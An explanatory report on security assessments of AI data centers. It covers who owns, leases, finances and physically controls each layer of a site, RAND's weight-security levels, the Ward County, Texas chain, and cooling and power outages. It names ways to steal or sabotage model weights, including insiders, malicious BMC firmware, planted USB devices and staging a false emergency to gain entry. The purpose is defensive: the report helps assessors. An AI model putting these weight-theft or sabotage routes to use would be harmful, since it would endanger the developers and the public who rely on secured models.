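# Ownership, leasing and operational control in security assessments of AI data centers

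## What it means to control an AI data center

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of specialized computers that train AI models and run them for users. Several companies usually provide one together. A landlord may own the building, another company may run the power and cooling, and a third may own the computers and rent them out. The AI developer publicly associated with the site may own only the software there.

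*Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that a story about a technology giant "building AI capacity" can mean that the company owns the whole site, rents an empty building and fills it with its own machines, or rents computing that another company owns and runs. In March 2026, for example, Meta agreed to $12 billion of AI computing from Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips. The difference matters to security assessors because each arrangement gives different people the chance to copy, alter or stop what runs on the machines.

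### What there is to protect

Most attention goes to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why thieves would want them. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen model of that generation would cost an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words or so. The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender, because nobody can memorize or dictate terabytes of data. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, adds that a transfer of that size is harder to hide.

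Research secrets, the methods and design know-how behind a model, have no such protection. They are found in source code, documents, experiments and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. It proposes five "insight security levels" for these secrets, parallel to the levels for weights described below.

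An attacker may also want to damage a model rather than steal it. Poisoned training data can skew what a model learns. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, also cites research in which attackers tampered with the memory of AI chips and substantially lowered a model's accuracy. Defective chips produce wrong results even without an attacker, which probably makes sabotage somewhat harder to recognize.

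The machines also have to stay available. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at the largest sites fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that losing one machine can halt a training run of several weeks. An attack on the power or cooling can have the same effect. A company with no way to reach the weights may therefore still be able to stop the run, so an assessor has to ask about each asset separately.

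### Who might attack, and the RAND security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five categories by the resources behind an operation, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the matching category. The levels cover only the theft of model weights. RAND listed a benchmark set of measures for each level, some physical.

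| Level | Attackers | RAND's physical measures at the data center |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs; untargeted mass attacks | The ordinary security of a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Guards; entry for authorized people only; a visitor log |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, insiders such as disgruntled employees | Guards or locks at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders; routine sweeps for unauthorized devices |
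| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | More guards and electronic systems; logs of all access; no devices near the machines that store weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters; rigorous device inspections; most communication hardware disabled |

Two details are easy to miss. SL2 leaves insiders out, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. And for SL5 RAND makes a weaker promise than for the rest: such a system "could plausibly" stop most of the operations in question. (Whether a cloud provider's employees are insiders in the SL3 sense is a dispute of its own.)

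The benchmarks rest on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. Many of these methods involve no hacking in the usual sense. The list includes bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, compromised suppliers and physical access to machines, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another, so an AI developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a technician who can open the machines.

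The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. On the top levels, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

Companies have since adopted the levels rather loosely. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts RAND's goals for each level but explicitly not the concrete measures. It recommends "Security level 2+", which is SL2 plus defenses against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers, for models that could seriously help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, on the condition that the whole field does the same. An assessor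 who reads "security level 3" in a Google document can therefore tell which attackers Google has in mind, but not whether anyone sweeps the building for hidden devices.

Anthropic has further weakened the link between model capabilities and required security. The company once promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the most dangerous capabilities, but says Anthropic cannot commit to following this recommendation alone.

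*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, estimates that the leading companies are at about SL3, short of what defending against a state attacker would require. Nobody can certify that estimate against RAND's list, which RAND describes as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

RAND also judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, aim to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Their first draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and it covers sabotage and outages as well as theft. They would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connection. Some of this work has to start years ahead, since nobody can retrofit a building or a chip design at short notice. Some of it may also be beyond private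 companies, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Security Priorities* that labs face threats from states that no company can handle alone.

RAND addressed its security measures to AI companies, which makes them harder to apply when a company rents its data centers. A lab that rents its computers may not employ the guards, sweep the floor or keep the visitor log. Whether it meets a given security level then depends on other firms and on which part of the site each of them runs.

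### One site from the ground up

Land and electricity are the bottom layer of a data center. A property investor, a data center developer or the technology company itself may own the land. The power usually comes from the local utility, which owns the lines that feed the site.

In a leased data center, the landlord owns the building and the tenant supplies the machines, which may well cost more than the building. The property firm JLL, cited by Global Data Center Hub, expects the building and its basic systems to cost an average of $11.3 million per megawatt of capacity in 2026, excluding computers. It also expects about $1.2 trillion of new data center property between 2026 and 2030, and says tenants could spend another $1 trillion to $2 trillion on equipment to fill it.

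A facility operator runs the building's power distribution, cooling, guards, doors and cameras. The operator may be the landlord, the tenant or a specialist that either one hires. Industrial suppliers such as Schneider Electric make much of the equipment. In many new sites the cooling pipes run up against the chips, so the people who maintain the pipes may work within reach of the servers.

The computers in an AI data center are servers, which sit in racks, tall frames that hold dozens of them. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro build servers around them. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, estimate that a typical server with eight Nvidia H100 chips costs about $270,000. At that price, the owner may be the lab, a cloud company, or a finance company that never sends anyone to the site.

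Cables and switches tie the servers together. Patel and Nishball describe three separate networks in a typical cluster:

- The front-end network connects servers to storage and the internet.
- The back-end network carries the heavy traffic between chips during training.
- The out-of-band management network lets administrators monitor, restart and reinstall machines.

The firm that administers the servers, network and firmware is the cluster operator, often a cloud company.

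Firmware is software built into hardware, and the manufacturer usually writes it. Each server contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own firmware that works independently of the main system and connects to the management network. Guo and Tomlinson explain that a BMC can change how a server starts up and install firmware updates, and that malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system or even replacing the disk.

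The system software runs on top of the firmware and consists of the operating system, the chip drivers and the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines. Either the cluster operator or the lab manages it, depending on the contract. The last layer is the lab's own software, with its training code, data and weights.

Control of a lower layer often brings control of the layers above it. An administrator who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can restart the machine with different software, whatever passwords the lab has set. The main technical defense is confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted in memory and isolated from the machine's administrator while the chips process it.

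Official guidance does not yet cover every layer of an AI data center. Guo and Tomlinson deal only with the computing environment and leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats AI data centers as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate weights, algorithms and training data in one place. An assessor who examines only one layer can miss a firm with important control over another.

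### Ways of renting

Two kinds of company rent out most AI computing. Hyperscalers are very large general cloud companies, and Patel and Nishball count Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba among them. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, often in buildings they lease from someone else. The largest in 2024 were CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe and Lambda. The two kinds also trade with each other, so a customer who signs with one provider may end up on machines that another one runs. Microsoft, for example, was spending about $200 million a month at neoclouds in 2024, despite having its own data center teams.

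A lab can rent anything from a nearly bare building to ready-to-use computing. A powered shell is a building with electricity supplied, which the tenant fits out and fills with its own equipment. The tenant usually decides who guards the doors and who has physical access to the servers. In colocation, the customer puts its own servers in space that a facility operator runs, often beside other customers' servers. The operator controls the power, cooling and outer doors, and many operators sell "remote hands", a service in which their technicians do physical work on the customer's equipment on request.

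A lab that also rents the computers may get bare metal, which means whole physical servers without the provider's virtualization software. It may also get a dedicated cluster, where the provider owns or leases the machines and reserves all of them for one customer. A cluster can be both bare metal and dedicated. In any of these arrangements, the provider's staff may still administer the network and the baseboard management controllers (BMCs).

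### Four meanings of control

A company that says it controls a data center may mean that it legally owns it, that a contract entitles it to use the site or keep others out, or that its people can actually operate, open or change the machines. An assessor has to distinguish these meanings and also ask who would notice if somebody misused the ability to operate, open or change the machines, which companies seldom mention.

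Suppose a lab trains a model on a dedicated bare-metal cluster. A finance company owns the servers and leases them to a neocloud, whose contract with the lab gives the lab sole use of them. A neocloud technician opens a server and walks out with a drive that the lab had not encrypted. The lab sees a machine go offline, which is common on a big cluster. The colocation company that runs the building is best placed to notice the theft because it has the cameras and the door logs. The lab has the most to lose but may be the last of the four firms to find out. In this case, a different firm holds each of the following: title to the servers, the right to use them, the physical access needed to take a drive, and the means to detect the theft.

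A control table sets this out for a whole site, with one row per layer. Its columns record who holds title, who has contractual rights, who has the technical ability, and what evidence shows this. The last column also names the firm that keeps the evidence, since that firm is usually the one that could notice misuse. The table below covers the invented site, where the landlord is a property fund.

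| Layer | Title | Contractual right | Technical ability | Evidence, and who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Property fund; utility owns the lines | Colocation company | Utility and colocation company can cut power | Land register; utility contract |
| Building | Property fund | Colocation company, as tenant | Colocation company | Lease; both parties |
| Cooling and security systems | Colocation company | Neocloud, as customer | Colocation company | Door logs and camera footage; colocation company |
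| Racks and chips | Finance company | Lab has sole use, through the neocloud | Neocloud technicians; colocation company's remote hands | Equipment lease; finance company. Repair records; neocloud |
| Network | Neocloud | Lab has use | Neocloud administrators | Switch settings and logs; neocloud |
| Firmware and BMCs | Manufacturer holds the copyright | Neocloud, under license | Neocloud administrators; manufacturer, through updates | Firmware inventory; neocloud |
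| System software | Various software makers | Lab | Lab; neocloud, through the BMCs | System logs; lab |
| Lab's software and weights | Lab | Lab | Lab; possibly anyone who controls a layer below | Access logs; lab |

The lab appears under technical ability in only two of the eight rows, although a press release could fairly call this "the lab's new data center". The neocloud appears in four, including system software, which the contract assigns to the lab but the neocloud can still reach through the BMCs.

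In practice, a table of who holds title to each part of a data center and who controls it will have gaps. Title is easier to establish than control, because land registers and company filings are often public. No public register lists who knows the passwords to the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs), so an assessor may have to rely on interviews, confidential contracts, or inspecting the system itself. If the answer is still unclear, the assessor should record it as "unknown".

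## Who owns the land, the building and the chips

Legal ownership of a data center is often of little help in stealing from it. The chain of owners may include five or six companies, most of which never send anyone inside. An assessor still has to check each of them, because an owner or lender may have the right to send people to a machine that holds model weights, sometimes only after a missed payment.

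### The chain of owners

The landowner may be a farmer, an investment fund, a public body or a technology company. It sells the land, or leases it for decades, to a project company that a developer has set up to hold one site, also called a special-purpose company or special-purpose vehicle (SPV). Developers use these companies so that if a project fails, its lenders can claim the project's assets but usually not the developer's. In Texas Tech University System and Fermi SPE's *Ground Lease Agreement* (2025), for example, a state university system leases land to Fermi SPE, whose name includes the abbreviation for "special-purpose entity".

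The project company puts up a building and leases space in it to an anchor tenant, the main customer whose rent makes banks willing to lend. The anchor tenant, often a neocloud, may sublet some of the space. It may also sell computing to a customer who gets no right to the premises. The chips may belong to another special-purpose company, which rents them to whoever runs them.

Each firm normally has a contract only with its neighbors in the chain. Suppose the main lease lets the landlord's contractors enter on a day's notice. A lab that rents space from the neocloud is subject to that right. If the neocloud has promised the lab that nobody will enter without an escort, the lab can complain to the neocloud but probably cannot stop the landlord. An assessor therefore needs to read the main lease as well as the lab's own contract.

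Some landlords and tenants publish their leases. TeraWulf's *Amended and Restated Lease Agreement* (2025), filed with the US securities regulator, covers a site in Niagara County, New York. Few outsiders would recognize the landlord, Somerset Operating Company, or the tenant, Lake Mariner Data, but the lease also lists the land's tax-map numbers, which a security assessor can match with local records.

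### What a landlord keeps

A lease gives the tenant exclusive possession of the premises. In the United States, a commercial landlord generally cannot enter during the lease unless the contract or a local law allows it. Most commercial leases allow entry for certain purposes.

A ground lease covers only the land. The tenant puts up the buildings, which typically pass to the landowner when the lease ends. Until then, the landowner may have the right to inspect the site and to approve some construction or a change of tenant. The Texas Tech lease has separate sections on the landlord's right of entry, limits on transfer, and "quiet enjoyment", which is the tenant's right to use the property without interference from the landlord.

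In a powered-shell lease, the landlord also supplies the building and the electricity. It is usually still responsible for the roof, the structure and the main electrical feed, so its contractors return for repairs. Other landlords run the whole site. In November 2026, the data center developer Giga Energy signed a 10-year, $1 billion lease for a 60-megawatt campus in Hunt County, Texas, which it will develop, own and operate for an unnamed AI cloud provider (Bacudo, 2026, *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease*).

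| Lease | Landlord supplies | Landlord typically keeps | Who could get near the servers | Clause that guards against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground lease | Land | Site inspections; approval of some building work; the buildings after the lease ends | Rarely anyone before the lease ends | Inspections stop at the building's walls |
| Powered shell | Land, building, electricity | Roof, structure, main electrical feed | Roofers, electricians, inspectors | Notice, identity checks and an escort for every visit |
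| Landlord-run site | Everything except the servers | Power, cooling, doors, often the guards | The landlord's own staff, every day | Tenant's own locks and cameras on the server halls |

Any of these leases can also be "triple-net", which means that the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The landlord can still do the maintenance itself and bill the tenant, so an assessor can't infer from the term that the landlord stays off the site.

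A typical entry clause lets the landlord come in after reasonable notice to inspect, make repairs, or show the property to buyers, lenders and future tenants. The lab doesn't know these visitors. An escort removes most of the risk if visitors stay out of arm's reach of the machines, because plugging in a device like the attack cable RAND describes takes only a moment.

Emergency entry is harder to control. Leases usually waive the notice requirement in emergencies so that the landlord doesn't have to wait for an escort during, for example, a battery fire. An intruder could exploit this by setting off an alarm. The lease can still require the landlord to report every emergency entry, so that the tenant can search the area for planted devices afterwards.

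The landlord may also keep control of a substation, cooling plant or telecoms room that serves several tenants. The landlord's staff can then stop a training run without entering the tenant's hall. A lease clause requiring notice of planned outages helps prevent accidents, but the tenant needs separate equipment, or guards on the shared equipment, to protect against sabotage.

Most leases also require the landlord's consent to alterations. The landlord can therefore delay walls, vaults or cameras that the tenant needs for a higher security level, though the requirement gives no one physical access to the machines. A tenant planning such alterations should get the landlord's consent before signing the lease.

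### When the building changes hands

The buyer of a leased building normally takes over its existing leases and the seller's rights of entry, so a lab can end up with a landlord it never vetted. A lease can give the tenant a say in who buys the building, or a right to leave if the new owner is unacceptable, but such clauses make the building harder to sell, and a landlord may refuse them.

If a landlord defaults on its mortgage, the bank can force a sale of the building. In many US states that sale can wipe out a lease that ranks behind the mortgage, and the tenant then loses its right to the hall where its servers stand. Tenants protect themselves with a non-disturbance agreement, in which the bank promises to honor the lease after a forced sale. Banks often exclude some of the old landlord's promises from these agreements, so an assessor should check whether the agreement preserves the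 lease's security clauses.

### Lenders with a claim on the chips

Lenders take the chips in a large cluster as security for the loans that pay for them. This gives the lender a claim on the chips, called a lien. In the United States, a lender normally protects its lien by filing a public notice, called a financing statement, that names the borrower, the lender and the pledged assets. Assessors can search these notices, which are among the few public records of who could claim the chips.

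Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the commercial law that US states have adopted with small variations, a lender can take pledged equipment after a default without going to court, as long as it does not "breach the peace". Breaking into a locked building usually counts as a breach. The lender can also disable the equipment where it stands, or require the borrower to gather it and hand it over. A company that leases out equipment has similar rights against a customer who stops paying. If the borrower files for bankruptcy, the lender generally has to wait for the court's permission, and the lab may meanwhile depend on an operator that is short of money for guards and technicians.

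A lender that wants to remove chips needs the landlord to let it into the building. When it makes the loan, it therefore often asks the landlord to sign an access agreement that lets the lender's agents enter for a set period and take the equipment away. The lab may never learn of this agreement, even though it is the financing document most likely to give outsiders physical access to the servers.

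A lender that repossesses servers would mostly want the hardware, but the hardware may contain model weights. An AI chip's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but drives keep theirs. If the drives are encrypted and the lab keeps the keys elsewhere, the lender can't read them. Otherwise, the lab needs a contract clause that lets it remove or erase the drives before anyone takes the servers.

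Lenders seldom want to repossess used chips, because a running cluster with a paying customer is worth more. Lenders to large projects therefore often negotiate step-in rights, which let them take over the borrower's contracts or replace the firm that runs the project. They may also take the shares of the special-purpose company as security and sell the whole company after a default. In either case the servers stay in place, and the change may be invisible from outside. But if a new cluster operator comes in, its staff will get the administrator passwords for running machines with the weights loaded. I expect this to be a bigger danger to the weights than repossession. The lab can ask for the right to approve any replacement and for time to remove its weights first.

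Returning equipment at the end of an ordinary lease raises the same problem, but the lab has more time to prepare. A clause that requires the lab to return complete, working servers may conflict with its wish to destroy the drives, so the lab should buy the drives or arrange to keep them. The next customer may receive servers with malicious firmware left by the last one, so an assessor should ask who previously used any second-hand servers.

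### Companies that buy chips to rent them out

Some investors buy the chips through a special-purpose company instead of lending against them. The company borrows much of the purchase price, leases the chips to a lab or a neocloud, and repays its lenders from the rent. It may have no technicians but still have a right to inspect the chips, which can mean sending a contractor into the server hall to read serial numbers. If the lease allows it, the cluster operator can supply the inventory instead.

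Anthropic has been arranging finance of this kind for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. In August 2026 the investment firm Blackstone was discussing a second debt deal for renting TPUs, after a first package of $35 billion, according to *Ещё $36 млрд на ИИ Anthropic* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news item that relays Bloomberg. In October, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return* (Chang, 2026) described a $60 billion purchase of TPUs with a combined capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, reportedly code-named Project North Star. Anthropic was offering Blackstone a total return of more than 10% to help pay for it.

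Other companies have a financial stake in the same chips. Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, is behind $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The 9% interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash. Google has guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centers it does not own, up from $6.5 billion in September 2025, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). In one reported case, banks would lend $15 billion to Nexus Data Centers, a Texas developer, while Google guaranteed Anthropic's rent (*Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers*, MediaPost, 2026).

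A guarantor needs no access to a building while the tenant pays. If the tenant defaults, the guarantor may want to take over the lease it is paying for. If the guarantee allowed that, Google, which develops competing models, could become the tenant of a building full of Anthropic's machines. An assessor should therefore read the guarantee as well as the lease. Google or Broadcom could also have engineers on site as chip suppliers, whatever their financial role, and the support contract would show whether they do.

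Such arrangements will probably become more common. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, takes Anthropic's buildout as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of AI computing.

### Control in the accounting sense

Company accounts look like a natural place to find out who controls a data center, because accountants have to answer a question that sounds similar. Under the US standard ASC 842 and the international standard IFRS 16, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer the right to control the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment. The test has three steps:

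1. The contract must concern an identified asset, such as a particular server or one floor of a building. An asset fails this step if the supplier can in practice swap it for another throughout the contract and would gain from doing so.
2. The customer must have the right to substantially all the economic benefits from using the asset during that time.
3. The customer must have the right to direct the use of the asset, which mainly means deciding how and for what purpose to use it. If the contract or the asset's design settles those decisions in advance, the customer can still pass by operating the asset or by having designed it.

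Maintenance has almost no effect on the result. Both standards distinguish the right to operate or maintain an asset from the right to decide how and for what purpose to use it. In an example published with IFRS 16, a customer rents an identified server for three years. The supplier installs the server, repairs it and replaces it only if it breaks down, while the customer decides which data to store on it. The customer controls the server in the accounting sense, although the supplier's technicians can open it.

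A cloud provider may instead keep the right to move a lab's work to other servers whenever this benefits the provider. The contract is then for a service, and the lab controls no asset. But if the lab's data stays encrypted and the provider's administrators cannot read it, the weights may be safer under this contract than on the server in the IFRS example.

Accounts are still useful for finding leases, since the notes often give their length and value. The part of the test about whether a supplier can swap servers freely also matters for security. If it can, its staff can take away a machine the lab recently used, and the assessor should ask what happens to the drives.

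### The chain at Ward County, Texas

Nscale, a London-based neocloud, is developing an AI campus in Ward County, West Texas, on land that Ionic Digital owns. Microsoft is the main customer.

Ionic started as a bitcoin miner in January 2024, when it took over the mining business of Celsius, a bankrupt cryptocurrency company. It paid with shares, which went to Celsius's creditors. In December 2024 it ended its relationship with Hut 8 and now manages its own sites. The Ward County project had therefore gone through a bankruptcy and a change of management before any AI tenant arrived.

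According to Ionic Digital's *Form S-1* (2026), its application for a stock market listing, Ionic agreed in October 2025 to lease about 50 acres and the site's full 234 megawatts to Nscale Ward County LLC for 126 months, for about $1.95 billion in total. The lease is triple-net, meaning Nscale pays taxes, insurance and maintenance. Ionic is not responsible for construction. Fixed rent began on August 1, 2026, and the contracted revenue runs to January 2037, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Revenue Rises 31% as AI Leasing Replaces Bitcoin Mining* (2026).

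Ionic still manages the substation's maintenance, which Nscale pays for. People working for the landlord could therefore cut the power to the campus without entering a server hall. The rent suggests that Ionic provides little else. It comes to about $0.8 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $1.7 million at Giga Energy's Hunt County campus, where the landlord builds and runs the data center. Location and timing may explain part of the gap.

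Ionic had no debt when it reported its finances for March 2026, so no bank could force a sale of the land. The company plans to consider borrowing, so an assessor should check whether this has changed. Ionic also has little reason to start a dispute with Nscale, since leasing brought in 85% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

If Nscale stopped paying rent, Ionic could end up with sole access to a building full of running servers. Texas law lets a commercial landlord change the locks on a tenant who is behind on rent, unless the lease provides otherwise. It also gives the landlord of a commercial building a lien on the tenant's property inside. The lease may well rule out a lockout, and Nscale's lenders have a strong interest in making sure it does. Nvidia has also guaranteed the first five years of rent, up to $860 million, according to Quartr's *Ionic Digital (IOND) Investor Day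 2026 summary* (2026), which makes a missed payment less likely.

A separate company finances the equipment. Nscale (2026) announced that Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC could borrow up to $1.85 billion for Nvidia systems and their networking, storage and cooling. The loan is "senior secured", so the lenders have first claim on the pledged assets, which probably include the chips. The equipment would draw about 275 megawatts, more than the site's current 234, so the plan seems to rely on a further 89 megawatts that Ionic expects in the second half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval.

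Nscale arranged a similar loan at the same time for a partner-operated site in Madison, North Carolina, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* (2026). Lenders who wanted to repossess the chips in Madison would need that partner to give them access, while at Ward County they would deal with Nscale and possibly Ionic.

Microsoft is a customer of Nscale. Nscale (2025) said it would install about 104,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Texas and deliver computing services to Microsoft in phases from the third quarter of 2026. A lab that uses Microsoft's cloud could therefore be one step further from the landowner than Microsoft is.

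Microsoft may also share the site with other companies. It turned down an option on another 700 megawatts, and Nscale has been discussing the capacity with several other large customers, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). Nscale has a right of first refusal on further power at the site. If it declines, Ionic can offer the power to other companies or use it to mine bitcoin. Microsoft's payments to Nscale, which cover several sites, run to December 2033, about three years before the Ward County lease ends. Unless Microsoft and Nscale extend their agreement, another customer may then use the same halls.

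| Layer | Title | Contractual right | Technical ability | Evidence, and who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Ionic | Nscale Ward County LLC, as tenant | Nscale | Deed records, county; lease, both parties |
| Substation | Apparently Ionic | Nscale has the power; Ionic manages maintenance | Ionic and its contractors; the utility can cut the supply | Maintenance records, Ionic |
| New buildings | Unknown; the lease should settle it | Nscale, as tenant | Nscale and its contractors | Lease, both parties |
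| Chips | Probably the borrower company | Microsoft has use; lenders have a claim after default | Probably Nscale's technicians | Financing statement, public; loan agreement, lenders and Nscale |

If Microsoft has sole use of particular chips and decides what runs on them, it may have to record a lease in its accounts. Microsoft would then control the chips in the accounting sense, while Nscale's technicians replaced the broken ones. For an assessor at Ward County, those technicians and Nscale's contractors matter more than the landlord or the lenders, because they are the people most likely to work near running servers day to day.

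## Who runs the building and who can touch the servers

At Ward County, as at most sites, technicians and contractors work closest to the servers, and the facility operator decides which of them can enter. Few operators guard and maintain a building entirely with their own employees, so there are usually more companies with badged staff than companies named in the lease.

### What a facility operator runs

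Guards check people at the gate and in the lobby. A badge system stores which card opens which door and records each use. The operator also keeps the visitor list, the alarms and the camera footage. Uptime Institute's *Technologies and strategies to reduce risk* (2023) reports that data centers commonly hire outside guard companies. It cites a study in which about one in five sites had an attempted unauthorized entry within five years.

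Cameras and badge readers are computers on a network. *Data Center Security*, by the risk consultancy Kroll, describes them as increasingly split between suppliers and teams, which leaves blind spots and delays investigations. A tenant who wants to know who was in a room may have to ask several companies.

Separate computers control a data center's power and cooling. Building-management software displays temperatures, pressures and electrical loads, and sends commands to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that open valves, start pumps and switch between power supplies. Equipment suppliers often keep remote access so that they can fix faults quickly. Uptime Institute's *Cyber incidents are common — and often significant* (2024) found that a growing number of operators let suppliers and other outside firms onto their internal networks. The institute's earlier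 report, *Data center security* (2021), warned that outsiders could in some cases reach the control systems for power and cooling directly.

In Bloomberg's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, Anthony Ferrante of the consultancy FTI says that people overlook these systems, even though an attacker who took them over could shut down every computer in the building. The article also mentions Salute, a service company that works for 80% of data center operators worldwide. A dishonest employee or a stolen password at such a firm could affect many sites.

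An attacker who controls a data center's cooling software can stop a training run but can't use that software to copy model weights, whereas control of the badge software lets the attacker unlock doors for an accomplice who copies them.

Some companies outsource all facility operations. CyrusOne, a large US data center company, did so at roughly 50 North American sites, hiring the property firm JLL, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. Some CyrusOne executives wanted to standardize work across the buildings, while others feared that quality would suffer. Some potential tenants went elsewhere, partly because they wanted more of CyrusOne's own people on site in an emergency. QTS, a competitor, runs its facilities itself. CyrusOne still oversees its sites, so an assessor would have to enter both companies in the building rows of a control table.

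### When power or cooling fails

CyrusOne's site in Aurora, Illinois, houses the trading systems of CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CME owned the building until 2016, when it sold it to CyrusOne and leased it back for 15 years, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Since then, CyrusOne has been responsible for keeping CME's machines cool.

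On November 26, 2025, the day before Thanksgiving, on-site staff and contractors preparing the cooling towers for freezing weather did not follow the standard procedure for draining them, and the cooling system overloaded. CyrusOne first warned its clients at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, according to a confidential analysis described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME said that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and that several chillers eventually failed. At 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours after the first warning, CME emailed clients that its markets had halted (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The outage lasted more than ten hours and stopped trading in products ranging from gold to interest rates.

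The building never lost power. CyrusOne blamed human error, and industry executives also blamed the cooling plant, which was roughly 20 years old and lacked automatic controls that could have overridden the mistake. CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to switch to it because it expected a short outage from the information it had. A tenant like CME knows little about the state of the chillers unless the operator shares its readings. A lab can put its own temperature sensors in the server halls, but it also needs a contractual right to live data from the cooling plant.

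CyrusOne has since changed its cold-weather procedures and put more engineers on site. The failure also led Goldman Sachs to pause a planned $1.3 billion bond sale for the company. Many data center leases let a tenant leave after repeated outages, which gives operators good reason to prevent accidents but does little to deter an employee who has taken a bribe.

Newer plants with more automation also fail. Neiss (2026), in the German trade article *Google Cloud: Steuerungsfehler legte Cloud-Zone lahm*, reconstructs the loss of a Google Cloud zone in London on October 20, 2026. The site had two independent power feeds. After a load test six days earlier, workers had opened a circuit breaker to disconnect feed B for repairs, which left everything on feed A. Then an underground cable on feed A failed.

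The generators should have started at that point, but the PLCs still measured voltage on feed B, on the far side of the open breaker, and their program did not check the breaker's position. The primary controller and its backup therefore both registered a normal power supply and never sent the start command. The batteries ran out at 7:00 a.m. Power was back by 8:20, but the storage systems did not recover until 11:13, and it was 1:08 p.m. before 99.5% of customers' virtual machines were running.

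Google has corrected the PLC settings. An assessor should ask who can change such settings, because a deliberate change would have looked much like this mistake. Customers would have learned little from Google's public status page, *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), which first mentioned a power problem at 12:12 p.m. London time, almost four hours after the electricity returned.

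Cooling has caused trouble at other cloud companies:

- In 2019 a bug in another company's cooling control system contributed to a severe outage at Amazon's Tokyo data centers, according to The Stack.
- In May 2026 overheating at an Amazon site in Northern Virginia stopped trading on the crypto exchange Coinbase for almost seven hours, as Bloomberg's *Coinbase Resumes Trading After Seven-Hour Exchange Outage* (2026) reported.
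- On November 20, 2026, the neocloud CoreWeave switched off some of its machines to reduce heat at a US data center, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). Six days later outages.live listed a disruption to liquid-cooled AI servers in one hall of the same building.

Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks. The exception among physical incidents was a series of drone strikes in March on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Accidents are common enough that someone inside the building could hope to pass off sabotage as one.

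### How someone gets a badge

The colocation company Equinix publishes its rules for entering its data centers, which it calls IBXs. According to Equinix's *Visiting an IBX*, a person who works for a customer gets a permanent badge in four steps:

1. An administrator at the customer gives the person access in Equinix's online customer portal.
2. The person fills in a security profile there.
3. On the next visit, the person asks the guards for a badge.
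4. The guards record the person's biometrics and issue the card.

For a single visit, the customer's administrator opens a ticket with the visitor's name, which has to match a government ID. The visitor can enter the lobby no more than an hour before the appointment. Guards either escort the visitor to the space on the ticket or give the visitor a temporary card, which the guards wipe afterwards. An employee with the right permission can also bring up to five guests at a time, but the guests' badges don't unlock anything.

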